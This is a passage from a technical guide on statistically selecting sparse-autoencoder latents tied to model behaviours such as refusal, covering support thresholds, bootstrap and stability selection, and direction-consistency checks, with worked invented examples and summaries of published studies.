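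The position where activations are recorded also matters. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used six: the final prompt token, the question, the block of answer options, the model's written reasoning, the text of the correct option and the text of the strongest wrong option. Finding the last two requires the answer key, so they ranked latents from those positions separately. Of the top 300 latents from the other four positions, 99 had their strongest evidence at the final token, 93 in the options, 56 in the question and 52 in the reasoning. A search of only the final token could therefore have missed many of them. But trying all six positions and keeping the best result for each latent would increase the number of comparisons from 32,768 to 196,608.

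### Which score to use

Researchers compare the groups using the difference in average activation, Cohen's $d$, which divides that difference by the spread, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random prompt with the behaviour activates the latent more strongly than a random prompt without it, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the latent does not separate the groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

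These scores can produce opposite rankings. The table compares three invented latents that never fire on answered requests.

| Activation on the 40 refused requests | Mean difference | Paired $d$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on half of them and 1.5 on the rest | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 on ten of them | 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 100 on one of them | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The mean difference ranks the single accident first and the most reliable latent last. Cohen's $d$ reverses that order, but it depends on a good estimate of the spread. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses the raw difference in its shuffled-label test because the spread there came mainly from the SAE's reconstruction noise and inflated the standardised score.

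AUROC uses only the order of activations, not their size, so one extreme value can't dominate the score. However, a latent that fires on a fraction $q$ of the behaviour prompts and on no others cannot score above $0.5 + q/2$, which puts rare latents at a disadvantage even when they have no false positives.

Ma and colleagues repeated their selection with AUROC and with the ratio of firing frequencies, and found results consistent with those for Cohen's $d$. The choice of score may matter more with a few dozen prompts, where one extreme value carries more weight. Ranking by the absolute difference in means also finds latents that activate less when the behaviour occurs, which a search for increases would miss. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used this ranking in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, after standardising each latent's activations.

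### What counts as one observation

Rewording a prompt does not necessarily add evidence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues extracted activations from 1,472,694 prompts, but these came from at most 22,544 questions, each repeated in different templates, answer orders and response formats and run through two models. A latent that responds to an unusual word in one question will probably respond in every version of that question.

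Nourbakhsh and colleagues shortlisted only latents that were active on at least 100 prompts in one setting, meaning one combination of data set, model, dictionary, response format and token position. Each question can appear 12 times in a setting, so a latent could reach 100 prompts by being active on only nine questions. They also required evidence from at least two data sets, which gives some protection against this.

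A standard formula shows how much repetition costs. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and observations in the same group have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 40 invented pairs in families of 5 are worth 20 independent pairs if $\rho$ is 0.25 and only 8 if $\rho$ is 1. The correlation differs from latent to latent, so one data set can supply 40 observations of one latent and 8 of another.

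### What to hold out

The same reasoning applies to held-out data. If versions of one question appear in both the selection data and the test data, a latent that responds to that question will pass both. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore split the original questions before using them, with about 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and ran their interventions only on the test questions.

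Holding out individual prompts and holding out whole families test different things. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how latents respond to transformations of a prompt, does both. It tests the selected latents on new examples of the same transformations, then on a kind of transformation not used to select them. (It calls the set of selected latents a "support", a different meaning from the one here.) It also compares the selected latents with an equally large random set from the same pool of candidates. The matched controls in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* serve the same purpose, but exclude very dense latents, whose removal damages the whole reconstruction.

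In the invented search, the researcher uses all 40 pairs for selection, because splitting so few would leave too little data for either selection or testing. The researcher would have to write more families for a later test.

### The smallest p-value a latent can reach

Support is the number of independent observations in which a latent responds at all. It limits how strong the evidence for that latent can be.

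The sign test makes the limit easy to calculate. In each responding pair, the researcher notes whether the latent was more active on the refused request or on the answered one. If the latent has nothing to do with refusal, each result is like the toss of a fair coin. With $k$ responding pairs, the most extreme outcome is that all $k$ point the same way. The probability of this is $2^{-k}$ for each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

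$$p_{\min} = 2 \times 2^{-k} = 2^{1-k}.$$

The same lower limit on the p-value applies to any test that swaps the labels within pairs, because there are only $2^k$ distinct arrangements and, in a two-sided test, at least two of them are equally extreme. Other tests can give smaller p-values, but only by making assumptions about the distribution of activations.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of at least one false hit, here 0.05, by the number of tests. For 32,768 latents, the significance threshold is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and a latent needs a support of at least 21 to meet it. If a filter leaves 1,500 latents to test, the threshold rises to $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and the required support falls to 16.

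| Support $k$ | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most latents a search can test before this support is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 102 |
| 14 | 0.00012 | 409 |
| 16 | 0.000031 | 1,638 |
| 21 | 0.00000095 | 52,428 |

The 1,500 invented latents respond in only 10 pairs each, so none can pass, even if all ten responses agree. The researcher can either write more pairs or accept a shortlist with some false hits and estimate how many there are. At the same response rate of one pair in four, 64 pairs would give an average support of 16.

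Researchers who search for patterns in other kinds of data face the same problem. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* considers networks with seven nodes, which have around $10^{14}$ possible subgraphs. Correcting for all of them would make real differences almost impossible to detect. The statistician Tarone's solution is to count only the patterns that are common enough to reach the significance threshold. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) explains that the rest can never be significant, so leaving them out allows a less strict threshold without adding false hits. Under this rule, a support of 16 is enough in an SAE search if at most 1,638 latents respond in 16 or more pairs.

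Loose groups have a similar limit. Suppose $n$ of $N$ prompts show the behaviour, and a latent fires on $x$ of them in total, where $x$ is no greater than $n$. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) gives the smallest p-value as

$$\Psi(x) = \frac{n!\,(N-x)!}{N!\,(n-x)!},$$

which is the probability that all $x$ prompts fall in the behaviour group by chance. With 40 prompts in each group and $x = 10$, this is about 0.0005. The formula is symmetrical, so a latent that fires on 70 of the 80 prompts has the same limit as one that fires on 10. *CALDERA*, a method for finding genetic variants linked to traits in bacteria, relies on the same fact: a variant that almost every sample carries can't produce a small p-value either. If only firing or not firing counts, latents that are nearly always on are as uninformative as latents that are nearly always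 off.

### Why the filter must ignore the labels

Testing 1,500 latents instead of 32,768 is legitimate only if the filter does not use the labels "refused" and "answered". A filter on support meets this condition because swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of the difference but not its size, so the latent's support stays the same. For a useless latent, the support therefore gives no information about the signs, and the sign test remains valid for the latents that pass.

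The result is very different if the researcher keeps the 1,500 latents with the largest differences between refused and answered requests. Suppose there are enough pairs for very small p-values, and all 32,768 latents are useless. The latents with the smallest p-values are the ones this filter tends to keep, so the number that pass a threshold of 0.05/1,500 is about

$$32{,}768 \times \frac{0.05}{1{,}500} \approx 1.1$$

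on average. If the latents are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is about 66%, although the correction was supposed to keep it to 5%.

Counting responses only on the refused requests is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Suppose a latent unrelated to refusal fires in 14 pairs, on one prompt of each. If the minimum is 10 refused requests, the latent passes only when at least 10 of the 14 responses happen to fall on refused requests, which has a 9% chance. Every such latent that passes therefore already fires more often on refused requests before it is tested.

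Geneticists have debated such filters in studies of which genes are more active in one condition than another. *RNA-Seq workflow* recommends removing weakly expressed genes before correcting for multiple tests, because their counts are too noisy to show a difference. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* states that this is safe as long as the quantity used for filtering is independent of the test statistic when there is no real effect.

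*Filtering, FDR and power* is more sceptical. It argues that a filter which removes only noise must be related to the test statistic, and so distorts the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported hits that are false. In its example, Querec and colleagues filtered genes by the size of the difference between conditions, which extended their list from 22 genes to 65. They reported a false discovery rate of 5% for both lists, but when they checked 33 of the 65 genes with another method, they confirmed only 26, which suggests a true rate of 11 to 20%. The objection is weaker for a support filter followed by a sign test, because swapping the labels cannot change the support, whereas the filter in the example depended on the labels.

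### Counting support in families

A latent that responds to ten pairs could be responding in two families or in all eight. If it responds to weapons, it will probably respond to all five pairs in a weapons family, and in the same direction. In the worst case, each family counts as a single observation. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.5 for a latent that responds in two families and 0.008 for one that responds in all eight.

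At that level, a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents would require 21 families. So 21 families of two pairs are better than 8 families of five, although the total number of pairs is almost the same.

The number of families in which a latent responds also helps show what it responds to. Ten pairs chosen at random from the 40 would touch 6.3 families on average, and would fall within just two families about three times in 100 million. A latent that responds to ten pairs from only two families therefore almost certainly responds to something specific to those families, such as their topics or templates. To filter out such latents, the researcher can require responses in a minimum number of families as well as pairs. Neither requirement uses the labels. Whether the responses have the same sign in each family is a separate check.

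### Setting the threshold

If the minimum support is too low, irrelevant latents will pass by chance. An irrelevant latent that responds in three pairs has the same sign in all three a quarter of the time. Among 10,000 such latents, about 2,500 will look perfectly consistent.

A high minimum support removes these spurious hits, but it also removes real latents that fire rarely. Suppose a refusal latent fires on 30% of refused requests and on no answered ones. In a set of 40 pairs, it has an 80% chance of reaching a support of 10 but only a 12% chance of reaching 16. Feature splitting makes this worse because it can produce latents that fire even less often. A latent that fires on one suitable prompt in ten would need about 160 pairs to average a support of 16.

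A high minimum also favours dense latents, which fire on much of any text and often track punctuation or formatting. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared their latents with those selected by HalluSAE, a method that ranks latents by their estimated effect on the answer. The median HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for their own. They also scored latents for dependence on the answer letter, the template, the answer order and properties of the text. The score is the highest of four percentile ranks and the cutoff is 80%, so 59% of latents would exceed it even if the four ranks were unrelated. The HalluSAE latents did much worse, with 95.5% exceeding the cutoff.

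Many searches therefore set an upper limit as well. Nourbakhsh and colleagues excluded latents active on 95% or more of prompts. Feldman and colleagues excluded those active in more than 70% of their corpus and those whose activation never varied. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, excludes latents that fire more than 2% or less than 0.001% of the time. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find the words on which two language models perform differently, sets only a lower limit of 10 activations. These limits are not interchangeable, because a latent that fires on 2% of tokens may fire at least once in nearly every long document.

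### Two published filters

Hoang and colleagues set an unusually strict minimum. They were looking for "pointer-like" latents, which support an operation on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, whatever that word is. For each of four tasks, they wrote 50,000 examples in 1,000 families and used only those that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly. They kept a latent if it was active on at least 90% of all examples and on at least 90% of the examples in at least 90% of the families. In three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, this left between 4 and 78 latents per task and dictionary.

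With so many families, sampling accidents are not a serious concern. But the rule uses no comparison prompts, so a latent that fires at the end of almost any prompt would pass. Hoang and colleagues addressed this afterwards by switching off each selected set and, for comparison, random sets of equally active latents. Accuracy fell further when they switched off the selected set in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. This shows that the sets matter to the tasks, but not that every latent in them does. The rule also excludes, by design, any latent that takes part in an operation only for certain words or topics.

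Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, set a much lower minimum because they wanted to map every biology concept in a textbook. They used two dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each and compared the biology text with textbooks on world history and geology. They required each latent to have a support rate of at least 0.0005 in the biology text and a total activation of at least 10. They also dropped the 20% of latents with the lowest support in each layer.

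They then ranked the remaining latents mainly by enrichment, meaning how much more characteristic a latent is of biology than of the other subjects, and localisation, meaning how concentrated its activity is in particular chapters or sections. A language model reviewed the top 30,000, judging whether each latent's concept was visible in the text, belonged to biology and was distinctive. The support filter depends on the labels because it counts only activity in the biology text. That is acceptable for a broad shortlist, but a p-value corrected for only the surviving latents would be too small.

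Winnicki and colleagues favor latents that fire mostly in one chapter, because a concept such as respiration belongs there. Hoang and colleagues instead reject latents that fire in only some families, because an operation such as copying should not depend on the words involved. A search for a general refusal latent is closer to the second case, since a latent that responds in only one family is more likely to represent that family's topic than refusal.

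## Use the bootstrap, and know what it cannot show

A latent can respond to many prompts and still get most of its score from one or two of them. Researchers check for this with the bootstrap, drawing new data sets at random from the original and rescoring every latent on each. If a latent's score changes a lot between draws, the score depends heavily on which prompts the researcher happened to write.

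### Resample whole families

In the invented refusal search, the researcher has 40 pairs of prompts in eight families of five. For each bootstrap draw, the researcher picks eight families at random with replacement, keeping the pairs in each family together. Some families appear two or three times and others drop out. The researcher then rescores all 32,768 latents and repeats any earlier choice that used the labels, such as picking the best token position for each latent. A few thousand draws take little time because the model only has to run once.

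Drawing pairs one at a time would be simpler, but it would treat related pairs as independent and make the intervals too narrow. They would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4 if the pairs in a family have a correlation of 0.25, and by a factor of 2.2 if the correlation is 1.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, for example, reports 96 answers from a small language model to eight questions about itself, 12 per question. The model included a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of the answers. The 95% interval for that rate is 79.4% to 92.7% if the answers are treated as independent, and 77.1% to 96.9% if whole questions are resampled.

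Eight families are also very few to resample. Even if family averages are normally distributed, a 95% interval from eight families will exclude zero for about 11% of useless latents instead of 5%. With 40 independent pairs, it will exclude zero for about 6%.

### Two rules for keeping a latent

The interval rule takes the middle 95% of a latent's resampled scores and keeps the latent if that range excludes zero. The inclusion rule keeps a latent if it ranks among the top $k$, say the top 50, in most of the resamples.

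Any number of latents can pass the interval rule, because it compares each latent's interval with zero. The inclusion rule ranks latents against each other and selects only $k$ in each resample, so a latent with a small but steady effect can have an interval well above zero and never reach the top 50.

The opposite can happen too. One latent in the previous section activated at 100 on a single refused request and at zero everywhere else. If the researcher resamples the 40 pairs individually, 64% of the resamples will contain that request. The latent's average difference will be very large in those, so it may well be in the top 50 "most of the time". Its interval includes zero because its score is exactly zero in the other 36% of resamples. Requiring an inclusion rate of 90% would remove this latent, but one with three such requests could still pass, since 96% of resamples contain at least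 one of them.

With better-behaved scores, the inclusion rule gives some protection against luck. Suppose all 32,768 latents are useless, independent and equally noisy. The best will typically have a $z$ of about 4.1, as in the earlier table. Resampling adds more noise to every score, which raises the cutoff for the top 50 from about 3.0 to 4.2. The best latent therefore makes the top 50 in slightly under half of the resamples. This is only a rough guide, because real latents are neither independent nor equally noisy.

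Neither rule corrects the inflated scores of latents that a search has selected. In the earlier example, the top latent of 32,768 had an observed effect of 0.77 and a true effect of 0.22. Its bootstrap interval would run from roughly 0.46 to 1.08, entirely above the true effect, because the resamples centre on the observed effect.

### Why sparse latents pass too easily

The interval rule fails badly for latents that respond rarely. Suppose a latent responds in 4 of 40 independent pairs, and is more active on the refused request in all four. A resample can repeat or omit these responses, but it cannot contain one in the other direction. The score is therefore positive unless the resample misses all four pairs, which happens with probability

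$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015.$$

The lower end of a 95% interval is the score that 2.5% of resamples fall below. Only 1.5% of the resamples give a score of zero, so the interval excludes zero. But if the latent has nothing to do with refusal, its four responses will all have the same sign 12.5% of the time. The test's error rate is therefore at least 12.5%, rather than the 5% it appears to be.

| Pairs in which the latent responds | Resamples that miss all of them | Does the 95% interval exclude zero if all signs agree? | Chance that random signs all agree |
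|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4% | No | 25% |
| 4 | 1.5% | Yes | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | Yes | 6.3% |
| 6 | 0.2% | Yes | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | Yes | 0.2% |

More resamples would not help, because they would only measure the 1.5% more precisely. The remedy is a minimum support, applied before the bootstrap.

When families are resampled, the problem begins with latents that respond in three of the eight families. A latent that responds in only two will be missing from 10% of resamples, so its interval includes zero. A latent that responds in three is missing from only 2.3%, and it passes if its effect has the same sign in all three. If the sign is constant within each family, a quarter of useless latents with this support will pass. This is another reason to set a minimum support in families as well as pairs.

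Even with enough support, the bootstrap does not correct for the number of latents searched. In the invented search, 1,500 latents respond in ten pairs each. If the pairs are independent and the responses equally strong, the interval excludes zero whenever at least nine of the ten responses have the same sign. If none of the latents had a real effect, each would still have a 2.1% chance of passing, so about 32 of the 1,500 would pass.

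### Stability selection

A stricter rule is to keep only the latents that make the shortlist in every resample. Bach (2009), in *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap*, studied this rule for the lasso, a regression method that sets most of its coefficients to zero. With few variables and plenty of data, the lasso selects the relevant variables almost every time and the irrelevant ones only sometimes, so keeping only the variables it always selects removes the irrelevant ones.

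The argument does not carry over to a wide dictionary. One step in the proof is informative only if the number of observations exceeds the fourth power of the number of variables, which is about $10^{18}$ for 32,768 latents. Bach thinks this requirement could be relaxed. But in his experiments with high-dimensional data, resampling whole observations no longer reliably identified the right variables. He addressed this by running the lasso once with a stricter setting and bootstrapping only within the variables it selected.

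Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a method that does limit the number of false selections. The researcher repeatedly draws half of the data without replacement, runs the search on that half and shortlists the top latents. A latent survives if its inclusion rate, the share of halves in which it makes the shortlist, reaches a chosen threshold $\pi$. If the search covers $p$ latents and shortlists $q$ of them each time, the expected number $V$ of useless latents that survive satisfies

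$$E[V] \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 32,768 latents, a shortlist of 50 and a threshold of 90%, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{0.8}\cdot\frac{2{,}500}{32{,}768} \approx 0.1,$$

or about one false survivor in every ten searches.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if the researcher uses both halves of each random split, a version Shah and Samworth introduced in *Variable selection with error control* (2011). Suppose a useless latent makes any one shortlist with probability $q/p$. The two halves share no data, so it makes both shortlists with probability $(q/p)^2$. To appear in 90% of all shortlists, it must make both shortlists in at least 80% of the splits. The chance of this is at most $(q/p)^2/0.8$, because otherwise the latent would make both shortlists with probability above $(q/p)^2$. Summing this chance over $p$ latents gives the bound. The argument requires independent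 halves, so the researcher should split families rather than individual prompts.

Shortlisting 100 latents instead of 50 quadruples the limit to 0.38. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) explains that a researcher can either choose the threshold to meet a target for false selections, or fix the threshold and adjust how many variables each run selects.

### What the bound assumes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's result assumes that the search does at least as well as random guessing. It also assumes, as *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) states, that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is implausible for an SAE, because some latents respond far more often than others. If only the 1,500 latents with a support of 10 have a realistic chance of making the shortlist, $p$ should be 1,500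 and the limit rises to 2.1. To bring it back to 0.1, the researcher would have to shortlist only about 11 latents from each half.

Shah and Samworth avoid both assumptions by instead bounding the number of survivors that had a low chance of being shortlisted. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that "low" usually means no higher than the average, $q/p$. The bound holds even with a single split, and it becomes tighter under mild assumptions about how selection probabilities are distributed.

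This guarantee does not rule out spurious latents that are selected consistently. If every refused request in the data contains the word "weapon", a latent for that word will make the shortlist in nearly every half. Because it has a high chance of selection, the bound does not count it as an error.

Using half the data also makes real latents harder to find. A latent with a true effect of 0.5 has an expected $z$ of 3.2 in 40 independent pairs but 2.2 in 20. If the other latents are useless, the cutoff for the top 50 is about 3.0, and this latent makes the shortlist in about a quarter of the halves. The researcher would need about 144 pairs in total for its average inclusion rate to reach 90%.

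### How near-duplicates split the vote

In *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), Faletto and Bien point out that the method depends on how well it ranks the variables. Near-duplicate latents, which are common in wide dictionaries, can spoil that ranking.

Suppose two latents respond to refusals in almost the same way. The lasso will usually select whichever fits the current half of the data slightly better and leave out the other, because it adds almost nothing. Each latent then has an inclusion rate of about 50%, so neither meets a 90% threshold, although every shortlist contains one of them. A search that scores latents separately does not penalise duplicates, but its shortlist still has limited places. If 50 places are filled from 100 latents of similar strength, the average inclusion rate of those latents is 50%.

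One remedy is to group the duplicates and record how often any member of the group makes the shortlist. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) do this in *SeqMaestro* with properties of DNA and RNA sequences. In one task, they compared DNA segments that regain a chemical mark quickly after replication with segments that regain it slowly. Six of their nine interpretable models relied on the density of CpG, a C followed by a G. Between them, the models expressed it in eight ways, including a plain count and a ratio of observed to expected pairs. Saveliev and colleagues grouped these into one concept because their values were nearly identical on the same sequences.

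They then checked how often each property reappeared in 100 random halves of the data. All eight versions of CpG density were reliable, so here grouping mainly prevented one finding from being counted as eight. No single sequence position reappeared reliably, which suggested the signal was spread across the whole segment.

The researcher can group SAE latents by the correlation of their activations across prompts, without looking at the labels. Similar decoder directions are not enough to group them. A large group has more chances to make the shortlist than a single latent, so the researcher needs to recalculate the bound with $p$ as the number of groups and $q$ as the number of groups shortlisted each time.

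Saveliev and colleagues also caution that stability within one data set is weaker evidence than a repeat of the result on independent data.

### Two halves of one experiment

Comparing two halves gives a simple measure of stability, and it is a more demanding test than comparing bootstrap resamples, which share many prompts. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) made this comparison in a study of brain scans. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, and a regression selected the latents that best predicted the response of each voxel, a small unit of the brain image. The latents came from a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 32,000 entries.

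Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two separate sets, repeated the selection on each, and compared the 15 latents selected for the most voxels in each set. The two lists contained 19 different latents and shared 11 of them, an overlap of 0.58. By chance, two lists of 15 would share about two latents, even if both were drawn only from the 122 active latents in the SAE's most general group, which the regressions favoured.

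For individual voxels, the overlap was much lower, averaging 0.24 for those that respond to abstract sentences and 0.19 for those that respond to concrete ones. If each half selected 18 latents for a voxel, the average in the main analysis, the two halves would share about six or seven. The broad pattern across many voxels was therefore fairly stable, but the list of latents for any one voxel was not. A search for a single behaviour is more like the analysis of one voxel, because it can't average out noise across many voxels.

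Two details limit the comparison. The halves were not completely independent, because Lepori and colleagues had chosen the voxels using responses to all 200 sentences. Most latents also fired on few sentences. Of the 10,968 that fired on at least one, only about 220 fired on 50 or more. A latent that fires on four sentences has about a 6% chance of not firing in any given half.

### Stable latents with unreliable labels

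*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows how a latent can do perfectly in the bootstrap and still have a misleading label. The study used 4,000 answers from the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, 100 for each of 40 prompts. Half the prompts were introspective, such as a question about what fascinates the model, and half were practical, such as a request for a recipe.

The study searched for latents behind the model's habit of answering introspective questions in philosophical language. It compared 1,633 introspective answers that used at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "philosophy", with 1,994 practical answers and 367 introspective answers that used none of the words. It then resampled the answers within each group 500 times and recorded the top 50 latents each time.

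All 12 of the main latents were in the top 50 in every resample. The 95% interval for rank was 1 to 2 for the latent labelled "philosophy-of-mind", 8 to 17 for "AI self-disclaimer", and 3 to 22 for "wonder/cosmos". At each of three other layers, the top 12 latents were also in the top 50 in all 300 resamples.

These figures probably overstate the stability. The main text calls the method "cluster resampling", but the appendix describes drawing individual answers from each group, even though the answers came from only 40 prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of just 0.1, the 4,000 answers carry about as much information as 370 independent ones. A latent that only detects one of the eight words could also score well in every resample, because the groups were defined by those words.

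The study then steered the model by strengthening or weakening individual latents. Strengthening the "AI self-disclaimer" latent cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. Weakening it also cut the share, to 72.9% and then 3.1%. If the label were right, strengthening the latent should have raised the share, or at least not lowered it.

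At the moderate positive strength, the model often replaced the disclaimers with musings about thought and introspection. Only 12 of those 96 answers were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, although the study did not bootstrap that model's ranking. Weakening the latent cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share of answers using "we" from 5.6% to 100%. About 89% of the steered answers were free of repetition.

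The label was uncertain even before steering. Two independent runs of a language model labelled the Qwen latent from four of the answers that activated it most strongly, and both described introspective self-reflection without mentioning disclaimers.

When the philosophy, disclaimer and wonder latents were suppressed together, the model kept the format of its answers but filled 7 of 72 with invented codes and product names. Some of these were recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. None of the latents' labels suggests this effect. It never occurred in 360 answers with five other sets of three latents, matched for the size of the change. Suppressing the philosophy latent alone, strongly enough to cause the same overall distortion, produced it in 1 of 90 answers. The confidence intervals for 7 in 72 and 1 in 90 overlap slightly, so the evidence for a joint effect is weaker than it appears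 from the comparison with other sets.

The study does not establish how often labels fail in this way. A screen of all 50 top latents for similar switches in style flagged only one, which turned out to be repetitive text. The screen also missed the disclaimer latent, the case that had prompted it.

The philosophy latent's label was better supported. Suppressing the latent cut the share of introspective answers with philosophical words from 93% to 9%, though the text also became repetitive. Both this latent and the disclaimer latent had a bootstrap inclusion rate of 100%, so those rates could not be used to predict which label would be better supported.

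## Check direction consistency and leave each example out in turn

The bootstrap shows how much a latent's average score varies, but that average can combine positive and negative differences. In the invented refusal search, suppose a latent is more active on the refused request by 4 in seven pairs, less active by 1 in three pairs, and unchanged in the other 30. If the pairs are independent, its bootstrap interval excludes zero, even though three of the ten pairs in which its activity changes are evidence against it detecting refusal.

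Direction consistency is the share of a latent's responses that have the more common sign. For this latent it is 70%. A researcher can require a minimum, such as 90%, and then leave out each pair or family in turn to see whether the result depends on any one of them.

"Direction" here means whether a latent rises or falls, not its decoder direction. Two latents from different dictionaries can share a decoder direction even if only one of them rises consistently on refused requests.

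### Counting signs or weighing them

Counting signs gives every response an equal vote, however small it is. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a version that gives larger values more weight. For each latent $j$ they collected signed evidence $s_{j,r}$ from models trained to predict things such as whether an answer was wrong, and gave more weight to models that did well on validation data. They then calculated

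$$c_j = \frac{\left|\sum_r s_{j,r}\right|}{\sum_r |s_{j,r}|}$$

and required a value of at least 0.60. If all the pieces of evidence are equally large, a split of four to one gives exactly 0.60, so the threshold matches a sign count of 80%.

When the pieces are unequal, the two measures can give opposite directions. One value of +10 and five of −0.5 also give 0.60, since $(10 - 2.5)/12.5 = 0.60$. The latent passes as consistently positive, although five of its six values are negative. By sign count, it is 83% consistent in the negative direction. Weighting by size makes sense if the small values are mostly noise, and counting signs is safer if one extreme value could dominate. A researcher who counts signs should also check that the majority sign matches the sign of the average difference, which it does not in this example.

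### The redistribution sensitivity score

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* builds a complete selection rule, the redistribution sensitivity score (RSS), from sign counts. It is meant to find latents that change in the same way whenever someone makes a particular edit to a prompt, such as putting an irrelevant sentence in front of it.

The method compares one clean prompt with $n$ altered versions and records how much each latent's activation changes at the same word. Any change larger than 0.00001 counts as a response. If the latent rises in $n^+$ versions and falls in $n^-$, its response rate $r$ and consistency $c$ are

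$$r = \frac{n^+ + n^-}{n}, \qquad c = \frac{\max(n^+, n^-)}{n^+ + n^-}.$$

A latent is eligible if both are at least 0.8 and it is among the 400 latents with the largest average change, ignoring sign. RSS keeps the 20 eligible latents with the largest changes, the set the paper calls the "support".

Suppose a latent's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5, 6, 4, 5 and 1 on five altered versions. The changes are +3, +4, +2, +3 and −1, so $r$ is 1, $c$ is 0.8, and the latent is consistent enough to pass. If the fourth version had left the activation at 2, $r$ would be 0.8, $c$ would be 0.75, and the latent would fail.

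With five observations, these thresholds guarantee that no single removal can reverse the majority. At least four observations must respond. If exactly four do, all four must agree, because three out of four is only 75%. If all five respond, at least four must agree. In both cases, at least four changes point in one direction and at most one points in the other, so the lead is at least three. Deleting an observation can shorten the lead by at most one, and changing its sign can shorten it by two.

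For other thresholds $\rho$ on the response rate and $\kappa$ on the consistency, the lead as a share of all observations is

$$r(2c - 1) \ge \rho(2\kappa - 1).$$

With both thresholds at 0.8 this is 0.48, or 2.4 observations out of five, and the lead has to be a whole number.

### How well the direction holds on new versions

The proof covers only the five changes already observed, and a sixth could still be in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore tested the selected latents on prompt versions they had not used for selection. They used 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs from eight language models, including GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They altered each prompt in six ways: irrelevant context, a competing task, two kinds of wrapper, extra punctuation and substituted words. They used five methods for each kind of alteration, with three versions of each method.

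They selected latents on one version from each method and tested them on the others. The selected latents responded in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets of the same size from the same pool of 400.

The random sets did much better than a coin toss, probably in part because all the changes share one clean prompt. If the activation on that prompt is unusually low, nearly every altered version will show a rise. Suppose a latent's activations vary for reasons unrelated to the alteration. The clean prompt is then equally likely to have any rank among the six activations, and at least four of the five changes agree whenever it ranks first, second, fifth or sixth, which happens two times in three. In those cases, a new version would follow the majority 79% of the time.

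The matched random sets account for this, so the advantage of RSS is real. But comparing many refused requests with a single answered one will produce the same false agreement, so each refused request needs its own control.

A second test compared RSS with choosing the latents that changed most, regardless of sign. The RSS latents responded in the expected direction on 87.6% of new versions in Gemma 3 4B and 87.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 81.6% and 79.4% for latents chosen by size of change alone. Consistency therefore helps, but only by six to eight percentage points.

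The consistency threshold excludes more latents than the response rate threshold. In a smaller sample of prompts, RSS selected 13.2 latents on average. Lowering the response rate threshold to 0.6 raised this to 13.8, while lowering the consistency threshold to 0.6, which allows a three-to-two split, raised it to 17.4.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on each model's latents to recognise harmful requests. On new versions, the average RSS latent moved the classifier's score by 0.240 in Gemma and 0.370 in Llama, compared with 0.110 and 0.188 for the latents with the largest classifier coefficients. A latent that changes a lot will usually move the score a lot, so this comparison does not isolate the value of consistency. It also tests what the classifier uses, which may differ from what the language model uses.

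### How many useless latents pass

When there are few responses, useless latents often pass an 80% threshold by chance. For example, at least four of five coin tosses land the same way in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 37.5% of the time. The table gives the share of useless latents that pass if their signs are independent and either direction counts.

| Pairs in which the latent responds | At least 80% agree | At least 90% agree |
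|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| 16 | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.04% |

More responses can replace a stricter threshold. Requiring 80% agreement among 16 pairs removes as many useless latents as requiring 90% among ten.

If all 1,500 latents with ten responses in the invented search are useless, about 32 will pass the 90% rule. If the researcher accepts only latents that are more active on refused requests, about 16 will pass.

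These are the same 32 false hits that passed the bootstrap, because both filters admit the same latents when the responses are equally strong. In that case, passing both filters is no stronger evidence than passing one. The sign count adds information only when responses differ in strength, as with the latent at the start of this section.

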